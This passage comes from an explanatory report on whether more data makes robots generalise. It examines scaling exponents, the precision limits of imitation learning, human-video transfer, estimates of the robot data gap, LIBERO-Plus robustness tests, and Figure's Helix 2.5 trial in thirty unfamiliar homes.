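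New tasks remained harder than new places. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded at 80% of simple tasks it had trained on and 57% of familiar multi-step tasks, but only 32% of multi-step tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The previous best on those new combinations was 15%.

### Why next-action error can mislead

Next-action error is easy to measure because it requires only recordings kept out of training. But Lin and colleagues found that it often did not match performance on the real robot, so they used testers' scores instead.

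One reason is that there can be several good ways to do something. Suppose a bottle stands between a robot's gripper and a cup. Half the demonstrators move 10 centimetres left to get around it, and half move 10 centimetres right. A model that predicts the average goes straight ahead and hits the bottle every time. It is always 10 centimetres off, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that always goes left avoids the bottle, but it is exactly right only half the time and 20 centimetres off the other half, so its mean squared error is (0 + 400)/2 = 200.

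Modern robot models often avoid this by sampling one of the possible movements instead of predicting their average, but the usual measure of error still penalises them when the sampled movement differs from the recorded one. Closing the gripper too early also barely changes the measured error, and the measure doesn't capture how errors compound and take the robot away from the situations in its recordings.

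Generalist AI therefore uses a second measure, *reverse KL divergence*, which penalises a model for movements unlike those in the recordings, but not much for leaving out some of the ways people did the task. The company compared eight pretraining datasets on three groups of tasks, and the two measures sometimes gave different rankings. One dataset had the highest next-action error on two of the groups but the lowest reverse KL on two, so someone choosing data by next-action error alone might have rejected it.

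Xiaomi's experiments also show a mismatch between next-action error and performance on real robots. Making the model larger lowered the error only a little, but cut failures on robots from 39% to 21%. With 2,500 hours of data, the error eventually rose during training, a sign that the model was memorising its recordings. Even so, pretraining on those hours raised the success rate from 26% to 53%. The gains on robots were larger here than the error suggested, but in other cases they could be smaller. A smooth fall in error, like GEN-0's, is therefore encouraging but can't replace trials on robots.

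### When more data stop helping

The exponents also depend on how precise the movements have to be. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulation, where the researchers could set the required precision to the millimetre and run tens of thousands of attempts. In one task, a robot arm pushed a square peg into a hole. With 10 millimetres of clearance, the exponent was 0.72, so halving the failures would take 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres, the exponent was 0.19, and halving the failures would take about 38 times as many.

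The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

log N = m/(P − c) + n,

where P is the clearance, and m, n and c are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the required number of demonstrations grows without limit. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Tightening the clearance from 4 millimetres to 3 would therefore add four times as much to log N as tightening it from 5 to 4. At 2.35 millimetres, no amount of data would be enough.

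However, c depended on the setup. It rose to 3.85 millimetres without the camera on the robot's wrist and fell to 1.00 when the positions of the peg and hole varied less. It also depended on the demonstrations, which came from a program instead of a person. The original program paused at the hole to make small corrections, and it succeeded 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. A more direct program succeeded only about half the time, but c fell to 1.27 millimetres when a robot learned from that program's successes alone. The researchers think the corrections made learning harder because similar camera images led to different movements.

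This complicates the advice to record recoveries from mistakes, because these recordings can also make the right action harder to infer, especially for a model with little memory of its recent actions.

The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern. Most of the training sets had a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, but at 4 millimetres the fitted line implies that a 90% success rate would take around 200 million demonstrations, so part of the law was fitted to extrapolations. Nobody has yet tested the formula on a physical robot. The experiments do show that a better camera or clearer demonstrations can achieve what more of the same data can't. This counts against the strict reading but not the middle one, which allows such engineering.

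The shape of the curve is also uncertain for new objects. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 6,400 demonstrations of four tasks, such as fetching a particular drink from a crowded shelf. A separate program found the requested object and drew a box around it in the camera image, so the robot's network only had to learn how to handle the object in the box.

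For two of the tasks, the researchers varied the number of object types from 1 to 16 and tested each model on unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place. Like Lin's group, they found that new objects helped more than extra demonstrations of old ones. A power law fitted the results fairly well, with exponents of 0.76 and 0.72. But an exponential curve and a curve that levels off above zero both fitted better.

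If the shortfall from a perfect score levels off above zero, more objects will never remove the last failures. If it falls exponentially towards zero, progress will be faster than a power law predicts. The study has averages at only five points (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 types of object), which is too few to tell these curves apart reliably.

The boxes made a larger difference than most increases in data. With the same demonstrations, a similar network that received only written instructions scored between 40% and 63%, even though the researchers tested it only on familiar objects. The version with boxes scored between 88% and 95% on a mixture of familiar and new objects. This result is hard to count against the middle or broad reading because a trained network found the objects, though Sutton might object that the designers had built in their own idea of what matters in a scene.

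### Learning from video of people

More data can also change what a robot can learn from. Video of people is much easier to collect than teleoperation data, but Javed objected that a robot's body differs from a person's. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested whether broad pretraining on robot data helps a model learn from human video despite that difference.

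The researchers started from versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model whose training had covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of places and tasks in the company's robot data. Another version was also trained on data from other types of robot. They then trained each version further on robot recordings of a related task, with or without video of people doing the new task. The people wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and recorded three to five hours of video for each new task. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions, and the training treated each hand as another robot's gripper.

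With 0% or 25% of the variety, the human video did not help. With 75% or more it clearly did, and adding other robots' data helped further. These were the results with the full pretraining:

| Task | What only the human video showed | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying spices | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
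| Sorting eggs by colour | The sorting rule | 57% | 78% |

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports that a robot trained without human video stopped improving at egg sorting after about 60% of the pretraining data. With a few hours of human video, it kept improving. A developer who had tested only the first setup might have blamed the method for the plateau rather than the lack of human video.

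This supports the middle reading, because the researchers added a new source of data but no special method for matching hands to grippers. It also suggests that an approach that fails at small scale can work at a larger one. However, the threshold may be less sharp than it looks, because each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts and two of the tasks had all-or-nothing scores, which can make gradual progress look sudden.

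The robots mostly learned what to do rather than how to move. On the spice task, reasoning errors, such as attempting the wrong step, fell from 39% to 6%, while dexterity errors fell only from 29% to 23%. The kitchen and bedroom were new to the robot, but someone had already recorded video in those rooms, so the trials don't meet the standard of working in an ordinary home without data collected there beforehand.

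### The cost of reliability

Figure's Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of its attempts in unfamiliar homes. If failures fall in proportion to D^(−a), where D is the amount of data, reducing them from 44% to 1% takes 44^(1/a) times as much data. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how strongly the data requirement depends on the exponent a.

| Exponent a | Data needed for 10% failures | Data needed for 1% failures |
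|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 times as much | 1,900 times as much |
| 0.3 | 140 times as much | 300,000 times as much |
| 0.155 | 14,000 times as much | 40 billion times as much |

The second row is close to the rate in Xiaomi's trials, and the third is the average that Sartor and Thompson found for unfamiliar tasks. If either rate continued to hold as failures became rarer, scaling on the strict reading would be a hopeless way to build a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts. Even at the rate in the first row, reaching that level would be very expensive for a company that already has hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

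But nobody knows whether these rates hold that far. Xiaomi's data varied by a factor of eight, Lin's group stopped at 32 places, and the typical study in the meta-analysis covered a tenfold range. The failure rate might level off because of something the cameras don't capture, or fall faster once a robot learns to notice a mistake and try again. The robot arms in these studies all learned mainly by imitation, so the curves leave out the gains from corrections and practice, which more than doubled the espresso robot's successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

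Outsiders also have difficulty checking the largest results. The companies chose the tasks, ran the trials and own most of the recordings, and they have an interest in showing investors and customers that more data will bring better robots. The finding that variety matters more than repetition has better support, because several groups reached it with different robots and tasks. The results on GEN-0's stalled small models and on the threshold for learning from human video each come from a single company. Another laboratory would need a comparably large dataset to repeat either experiment.

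## How much robot data is needed and where it could come from

The scaling curves measured so far cover too narrow a range to show how much data a general-purpose robot would need in total. The best-known attempt to estimate the total is the "100,000-year data gap", which the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg described in a *Science Robotics* editorial in August 2025.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that developers use to train large vision-language models. This is easy to check for text. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through roughly 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. The biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter.

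The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot as a chatbot has would take 100,000 years.

That rate was soon out of date. The 270,000 hours of data behind Generalist AI's GEN-0, announced three months later, come to 31 years. The target is a bigger problem, because it equates an hour of robot data with an hour of reading. A video of a towel barely changes from one frame to the next, so it may teach much less than text does. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says he expects robots to need more data than language models. However, a household robot might need less because it doesn't have to know subjects like case law or organic chemistry.

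In July 2026, Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, estimated that a robot that understands open-ended instructions and works out of the box might need around 100 million hours of data (董, *机器人"ChatGPT时刻"最快两年*). That is 11,400 years, about a ninth of Goldberg's figure, but Yao was describing a robot that succeeds at common tasks only 70–80% of the time. He also runs a company that sells robot data.

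### Engineering first

Goldberg accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and thinks learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. To get there sooner, he proposes combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules for jobs such as planning a path or controlling a motor. Engineers can test and replace each module separately. A robot built this way could be reliable enough to sell, and it would then collect data while it worked.

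One of his examples is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages. In four years they sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. At that rate, closing the gap would take 18,000 years, and all the data would come from packages. The plan therefore depends on having thousands of times more robots at work, and in other jobs too. Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them, but that is still very different from washing dishes.

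The roboticist Chris Paxton had already responded to an earlier talk by Goldberg in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He aims for 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's language model Llama 2, and counts each camera frame as one useful token. At ten frames a second, one robot running nonstop would need about 6,300 years to collect that much data. Paxton multiplies this by ten to allow for idle time and useless footage, then rounds up to 70,000 years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. He then adds ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. He divides the time by ten for each, which leaves 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

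Dividing by ten twice, once for simulation and once for video, seems to reduce the estimate too much. Adding ten years of simulation and ten of video to each year of robot data gives 21 years of data, not 100, so the fleet would need 3.3 years. That is still short, but it assumes simulation and video are as useful as robot recordings. Paxton acknowledges they may not be if the hard part is the contact between a gripper and what it touches.

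Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues' *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), also published in *Science Robotics*, is a debate on the subject. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who argued for data, said that as his team added demonstrations of more tasks, robots began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand (The Robot Report's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics, data, and computing* (2025)). His colleague Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems built without models of how the world works may "work, until they suddenly don't".

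Goldberg's proposal fits the middle reading of "scaling alone" if the engineering only helps to collect data. If robots still needed hand-written planners after the data had been collected, scaling alone would have failed even on the broad reading.

### What each source records

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images and the robot's own movements | Most touch and fine finger control | A robot and an operator for every hour |
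| Handheld grippers | Camera images and the gripper's path | The robot's arm and its limits | A person with a portable device |
| First-person video | What the wearer sees, often with estimated hand positions | Forces, exact movements and robot commands | Small payments to wearers, then processing |
| Simulation | Everything in the simulated world | Accurate friction, contact and soft materials | Computation and engineers' time |
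| Robots at work | Real tasks, including failures | Jobs that robots can't yet do | Robots good enough for customers to pay for |

Teleoperation data match the robot exactly because the same motors will later carry out the movements. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Equipment has become cheaper. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost.

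Labour is harder to economise on, since eight hours of work produce at most eight hours of data. If operators worked 2,000 hours a year, 44,000 of them would need ten years to produce 100,000 years of data. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, excluding the cost of robots. The largest AI companies could afford that, so money is a bigger obstacle than time. Existing datasets are far smaller. Developers of leading models report 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the largest open dataset has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*.

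Handheld grippers, which Lin's group and Xiaomi used, let people record data without a robot. *WALL-SS* (2026) describes how software can convert the gripper's path into the same coordinates as a robot's if the cameras are properly calibrated. But a person may still reach around a cupboard door in a way the robot's arm can't.

Video from head-mounted cameras is cheaper still. A Chinese garment factory pays workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear a camera, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the news site 虎嗅. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from as many as 600,000 people. AgiBot's data company has passed 1 million hours using recording kits that need no robot, according to 虎嗅. Some of the people making these recordings don't know what they are for. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in an Indian factory for $90 a month,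 learned from a reporter that hers were for training robots (NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026).

Figure used simulation to get years of walking practice in a few hours, but simulation works less well for teaching robots to handle objects. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to compensate with variety, generating 5,704 hours of data in 94,200 simulated environments. Understanding AI reports that a real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate, but the researchers did not attempt tasks involving cloth or rope, or fitting one part into another.

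Robots deployed in real jobs provide the most realistic data, including mistakes that skilled operators rarely make. *WALL-SS* keeps recoveries from such mistakes separate from ordinary demonstrations, because they show situations that an imperfect robot often gets into. But Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, points to a "chicken-and-egg problem", in which robots must be useful before anyone will deploy them, but making them useful takes data.

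### How much of the video is usable

Figure's Index, a phone app that pays people to film chores and other work, is one of the largest attempts to get around that problem. When it launched publicly in August 2026, people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. At this rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years, and reaching Yao's 100 million hours would take a little over six. Figure also says it is on a path to growing a hundredfold, which would cut the 56 years to about seven months.

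However, those totals count uploads before filtering. Figure removes poor footage, checks for fraud, discards near-duplicates and limits how much it keeps of each task, but it doesn't publish what share remains. If a tenth remained, the 56 years would become 560.

Repetition could reduce the value of the remaining data. Index had 44,000 weekly users at launch, so the average user uploaded about seven hours a week, presumably often in the same few rooms. Every 1,000 hours covered 116 environments, or about one per nine hours. Lin's group found that extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping, so new homes are probably a better measure of progress than hours.

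Preparing the video can also cost more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put filming at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700. 易 reports that data collected without robots sells for only 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so the estimates probably cover different amounts of processing. At 100 to 800 yuan an hour, 100 million hours would cost roughly $1.4 billion to $11 billion.

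*Scaling Blind* argues that the industry has no accepted way to tell from a raw dataset whether training on it will produce a better robot. The surest way to find out is to train a robot on the data. Figure did this with two networks of the same architecture. It trained both on the same recordings of three chores, then tested them on those chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. The network pretrained on Index data succeeded in 56% of attempts, while the one that started from random weights succeeded in 9%, according to 腾讯科技. Each chore made up at most 1.9% of the Index data, according to 爱范儿, so the three together made up less than 6%.

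This is strong evidence that the video helps, but weaker evidence that Index is better than other pretraining, because the comparison network had no pretraining. Figure's earlier Helix 02 started from a model pretrained on images and text, and starting the comparison network that way might have narrowed the gap.

More video brings diminishing returns. In Nvidia's EgoScale project, performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours (陈, 2026, in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*). If the trend continued, another gain of the same size would take 400,000 hours in total, and the next 8 million. Less than 1% of the data came from robots, but the method still needed some recordings of people and robots doing matching tasks.

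Physical Intelligence found that without pretraining on varied robot data, its network represented human and robot recordings quite differently. The representations began to overlap as the robot data became more varied. Human video may therefore reduce the amount of robot data needed without replacing it.

### Is touch the missing data?

Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that human dexterity depends on touch and force, so no amount of video can supply what a robot needs. In his view, learning worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture those signals. Speech recognisers, for example, usually learn from sound that has been divided into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

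A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes films from Roland Johansson's lab in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

She did light the match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. The films suggest that fingertip touch makes people faster and more reliable, but not that such tasks are impossible without it. A camera can also pick up some effects of force, such as a sponge flattening, but not the first slight slip of a glass.

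Brooks cited Benjie Holson's household challenges as examples of what humanoids can't do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at them about half the time without force sensing, though they had learned from teleoperation rather than video alone. Tedrake's team has trained a robot with two simple grippers to core and slice apples that differ in size and firmness. These results are evidence against the claim that dexterity requires anything like a human sense of touch, but they don't show that robots can learn it from video.

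Figure's own work gives Brooks some support. He criticised the company's *Project Go-Big* for relying on human video, and the only robot skill Figure reported from video alone at the time was navigation. Figure later added touch sensors and palm cameras to its robot, which according to its *Introducing Helix 02* allowed manipulation that was "previously out of reach". The robot took a single pill from an organiser when its head camera couldn't see it, and pushed exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe (eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*). Figure added the sensors and cameras together, so it's hard to tell how much touch contributed.

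A robot may need much less touch data than video. It could learn from video what to do in a kitchen, then learn how hard to press from a smaller number of recordings with touch sensors. Genesis AI, a robotics company, already combines first-person video with recordings from touch-sensing gloves, according to 董. If combining the two is enough, Brooks's objection counts only against the strict reading, since the middle reading allows new kinds of data. Brooks also suspects that robots need a new way to learn plans that they then adjust by touch. That would count as a conceptual advance even on the middle reading, but he is more tentative about it.

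### How much practice people need

Someone who is awake 16 hours a day has been awake for about 117,000 hours by age 20. GEN-0 trained on more than twice that many hours of data. Yao's 100 million hours equal the waking hours of about 850 such people, and Goldberg's 100,000 years equal those of 7,500. So the number of hours can't be the main reason robots lag behind people.

The hours differ in quality. A child feels what it touches, chooses what to try and sees what happens, always with the same body. People also seem to learn more from each example. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that today's AI needs much more data than a person to learn a new skill, and that what it learns transfers less well to new situations.

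Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which weakens the usual objection that 20 years is a misleading total because evolution did people's pretraining for them. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. A robot model with 5 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Genes can specify a hand, some reflexes and the rough wiring of a brain, but they have no room for a trained network of that size in full detail. Much of what people inherit may therefore be a good way of learning. Forethought similarly says that the human learning algorithm evolved for hunting on the savannah but also works for string theory.

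It may be fairer to compare a person learning a new chore with a robot that already has broad training. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of recordings for most of Holson's challenges. 董 reports that Dyna Robotics says one or two hours are enough for jobs such as chopping celery. An adult might need a few minutes to learn the same job and could then do it in almost any kitchen. People are therefore still well ahead, but by much less than the lifetime totals suggest.

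All the estimates of the data gap assume that robots will keep learning about as inefficiently as they do now. Forethought expects AI systems to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, after which developers could collect the necessary data in a few months. Such an algorithm would count as a conceptual advance under the strict and middle readings if people invented it first. If larger models did, scaling would have produced the missing idea. However, neither of the two models that Epoch AI tested in October 2026 could match even one recent training method devised by people.

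## Robots tested outside their training conditions

Researchers can test a robot trained on any amount of data by putting it somewhere new and counting how often it succeeds. In a simulator, they can change one thing at a time and repeat the test thousands of times. In a real home, the height of the bed, the lighting and the space around the furniture all change together, so the test is more realistic, but it is harder to tell why the robot failed.

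### One change at a time

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of soup. Developers usually train and test a model on nearly identical scenes, and by 2025 several VLAs succeeded in over 90% of attempts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of the scenes, one at a time, and tested ten models on the results. Three of the models scored as follows:

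| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Viewpoint of the outside camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Textures of the table and background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Noise and blur in the images | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
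| Extra objects, or a target that has moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

A new starting pose lowered the performance of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 more than any other change tested. This is worrying because a model that can't start from an unfamiliar pose will probably also struggle to recover from its own mistakes.

A camera on the arm's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT handle new viewpoints because the researchers moved only the outside camera. When they blacked out the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The middle reading allows remedies like adding a wrist camera.

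Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the researchers moved the target. Fei and colleagues infer that these models had learned where an object usually sits rather than what it is.

Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, less than any other change except new textures. The researchers suspected that the models were ignoring the instruction, so they deleted it. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it. They then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and models still tended to carry out the original task.

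This resembles the driving model that braked when it saw the dashboard light. If a scene always comes with the same request, the robot can tell what to do from the picture alone, and more recordings like these would not help. Recordings of people making different requests in the same scene would probably help, and collecting them requires no new learning principle.

Practice in the original scenes did not help much under changed conditions either. RIPT-VLA, which uses RL, succeeded 97.5% of the time in the original scenes, but only 58.3% with a new viewpoint and 36.7% with a new starting pose. Those scores are almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's. The broad reading allows RL, but a robot that always practises under the same conditions may learn little about others.

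*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a second test built on the same benchmark, changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions or the task itself. It concludes that scores above 90% "largely reflect rote memorization". According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), a model makes 20 attempts at each of ten tasks for every kind of change. With 200 attempts per result, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

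It is fair to say that many of these models memorised, but the training data are partly responsible. When scenes barely vary, a model can match the recordings equally well by learning to reach for a fixed spot or by learning to reach for the soup. Marcus's network had the same problem because it saw only even numbers in training.

Scores on these tests rose sharply within a year. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports an 87.8% success rate across the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus for a *world action model*, which combines a world model with the prediction of robot movements. With a new starting pose, the model succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten models in the 2025 study. New camera viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult.

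In the same comparison, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 85.7%. π0.5 had broad pretraining on robot data, while the new model had none and instead used a training method that gives more weight to prediction errors related to the robot's actions. On this test, using either a better method or much more data led to nearly the same score, which makes the results hard to use as evidence for or against scaling.

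How much a method improves robustness can also depend on the pretrained network it is applied to. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applies one method, JAM, to two pretrained networks, Ovis-U1 and Wan, and tests each against a baseline on 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, with one attempt per task. Among the tasks with a changed camera, Ovis-U1 completed 71 only with JAM and 9 only with the baseline. For Wan, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be chance. Wan improved most on tasks with changed starting poses, where Ovis-U1 did not improve. Testing a method on one network is therefore not enough to show that it improves robustness in general.

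Other laboratories can download and run LIBERO-Plus, which makes these results easier to check than any company's home trial. But developers who know the seven changes can adjust their designs to them, and the simulated tasks are much simpler than housework.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, ran its own trial of the system in three homes that were not in the training data. The company says the aim was to work in new settings, not to learn new skills or show great dexterity. The robot put dishes in the sink and wiped up spills, among other chores, though it didn't always succeed on the first try. According to 胡, it worked through multi-stage tidying jobs for 10 to 15 minutes at a time.

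The Helix 2.5 trial in September 2026 was larger, with 30 rented homes. It used a humanoid, which has to walk around the furniture and keep its balance while it works. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), called working in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics when he announced the results.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) describes a test of a humanoid robot in 30 homes it had not seen before. Figure pretrained one network on Index, its collection of human video, then trained three separate versions of it, one for each chore. Each version stayed fixed across all 30 homes. The robot used the beds and sofas already in the homes, while Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these supplied items had appeared in the recordings of the chores.

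Before each attempt, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the bed. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
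| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the comparison was blind, which reduces the risk that staff favoured one network. Only the pretraining differed, so it must account for nearly all of the gap.

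The low score on toys is partly due to the number of toys the robot had to clear. If its chance of success was independent and equal for each of the 14 toys, a 40% overall success rate would mean a 94% success rate per toy. On the same assumption, 62% for four towels would mean 89% per towel. By this measure the robot was better with toys than with towels, even though its overall success rate with toys was lower. To clear all 14 toys 95% of the time, it would need a 99.6% success rate per toy, which means cutting its failure rate per toy by a factor of about 17.

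Figure also says that Helix 2.5 can recover from some errors. When the robot missed an object or failed to lift the duvet, it sometimes stepped back, repositioned itself and tried again, or walked round to the other side of the bed.

The success of pretraining on human video is a little surprising, because Physical Intelligence had found that such video helped only after broad training on robot data. Helix 2.5 was pretrained from random weights on Index alone. But Physical Intelligence had used only a few hours of video per task, far less than Index contains. With enough human video, broad robot data may be less necessary than Physical Intelligence's experiment suggested.

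### What Figure's scaling curve measures

Figure also pretrained four networks of the same size on four sets of Index data, each containing the previous set and twice as large. It then gave all four networks the same further training on the chores and measured their next-action error on recordings kept out of training. According to 腾讯科技, the error fell smoothly with each doubling.

Figure used the three smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest before training it. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that the forecast missed by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four runs. The company calls this the first scaling law for transfer from people to humanoid robots.

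This forecast was made in advance, which makes it better evidence than a curve drawn through known points, but it was a single forecast over one doubling, and it predicted next-action error. That measure may be a poor guide to performance, since in Xiaomi's trials a larger model made far fewer mistakes on real robots although its next-action error had barely changed. Figure compared success in homes only with no Index pretraining and with the full amount, and two points can't show whether success is levelling off.

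Xiaomi's failure rate was roughly proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.3, so ten times as much data about halved failures. Nobody has shown that Helix follows the same curve, but if it did, the hundredfold growth in data that Figure says it is on a path towards would reduce its failure rate from 44% to about 11%. Figure has nevertheless made an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing power to pursue scaling.

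### Two objections from competitors

Tony Zhao led the work on predicting movements in chunks and now runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics. He objected to the 183 failures and, according to GeekPark, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Sunday's own model, ACT-2, succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold clothes, or 99.1%. Hu says the trial covered nine categories of clothing and took place in homes new to the robot.

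The two success rates were scored differently. Each ACT-2 attempt meant folding one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Helix 2.5 on towels, so the difference in scoring explains only a small part of the gap. The rest might come from Sunday's focus on one kind of chore, the extra difficulty of controlling a whole humanoid body, or a better model, but the published numbers aren't enough to separate these explanations.

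Zhao is right about what a customer would need. Even at a 99.1% success rate, about one in four 30-garment loads would contain a failure. A badly folded shirt is a nuisance, but the same failure rate with glasses would soon get expensive. However, his objection is about whether Helix 2.5 is ready to sell, and a robot that is far from ready can still show that training carries over to new homes.

Sunday describes progress by how consistently a robot performs, how much real-world variation that performance covers, and how much extra work each new place requires. Figure tested three whole-body chores without extra work for each home, but its robot's consistency was low. Sunday's ACT-2 was far more consistent within one family of chores. Neither company has reported a robot that does many different chores in unfamiliar homes with 99% reliability.

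Nikolai Ensslen, the co-founder and former head of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but argued that the numbers prove imitation learning does not generalise. In his view, a system generalises only if it works every time it is put in a new place.

That definition combines two problems. A robot that failed 44% of the time in both its training homes and new ones would be unreliable, but the change of home wouldn't be the cause. A fairer test would measure how much the success rate falls from familiar to unfamiliar homes. Figure provides limited evidence on this from one representative task. Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of the earlier Helix 02 with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where it worked. Helix 2.5 also had far more pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect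 of an unfamiliar home.

The comparison with the network that had no Index pretraining also counts against Ensslen's claim. Both networks imitated the same recordings of the chores, yet the one pretrained on Index succeeded nearly seven times as often in homes neither had seen. Ensslen could reply that Index only widened the range of situations the robot could imitate, and that the robot would still fail outside that range. He may well be right, and Figure's trial can't rule it out. His argument would be much stronger if success stayed near 56% as Index grew.

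The choice of homes is another limitation. All 30 were rentals in one part of California, and the reporter for 极客公园 thought they still looked like well-lit show homes. Figure says the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but this is a weak test because the robot made an average of 14 attempts per home. A robot that succeeds only one time in five would have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. Results for each home would show whether a few were much harder than the rest.

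Figure ran the trial itself. Adcock posted four hours of footage, an average of 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts. The towels alone took more than five minutes in one demonstration, so the footage can't contain every attempt at normal speed. Outsiders can see that the robot sometimes works, but they have to rely on Figure for its success rate.

### Near-perfect results on practised tasks

The bed, towel and toy tests involved chores that Figure had taught its robots. Generalist AI, which developed GEN-0, has published separate results for tasks its robots had practised and tasks they had not.

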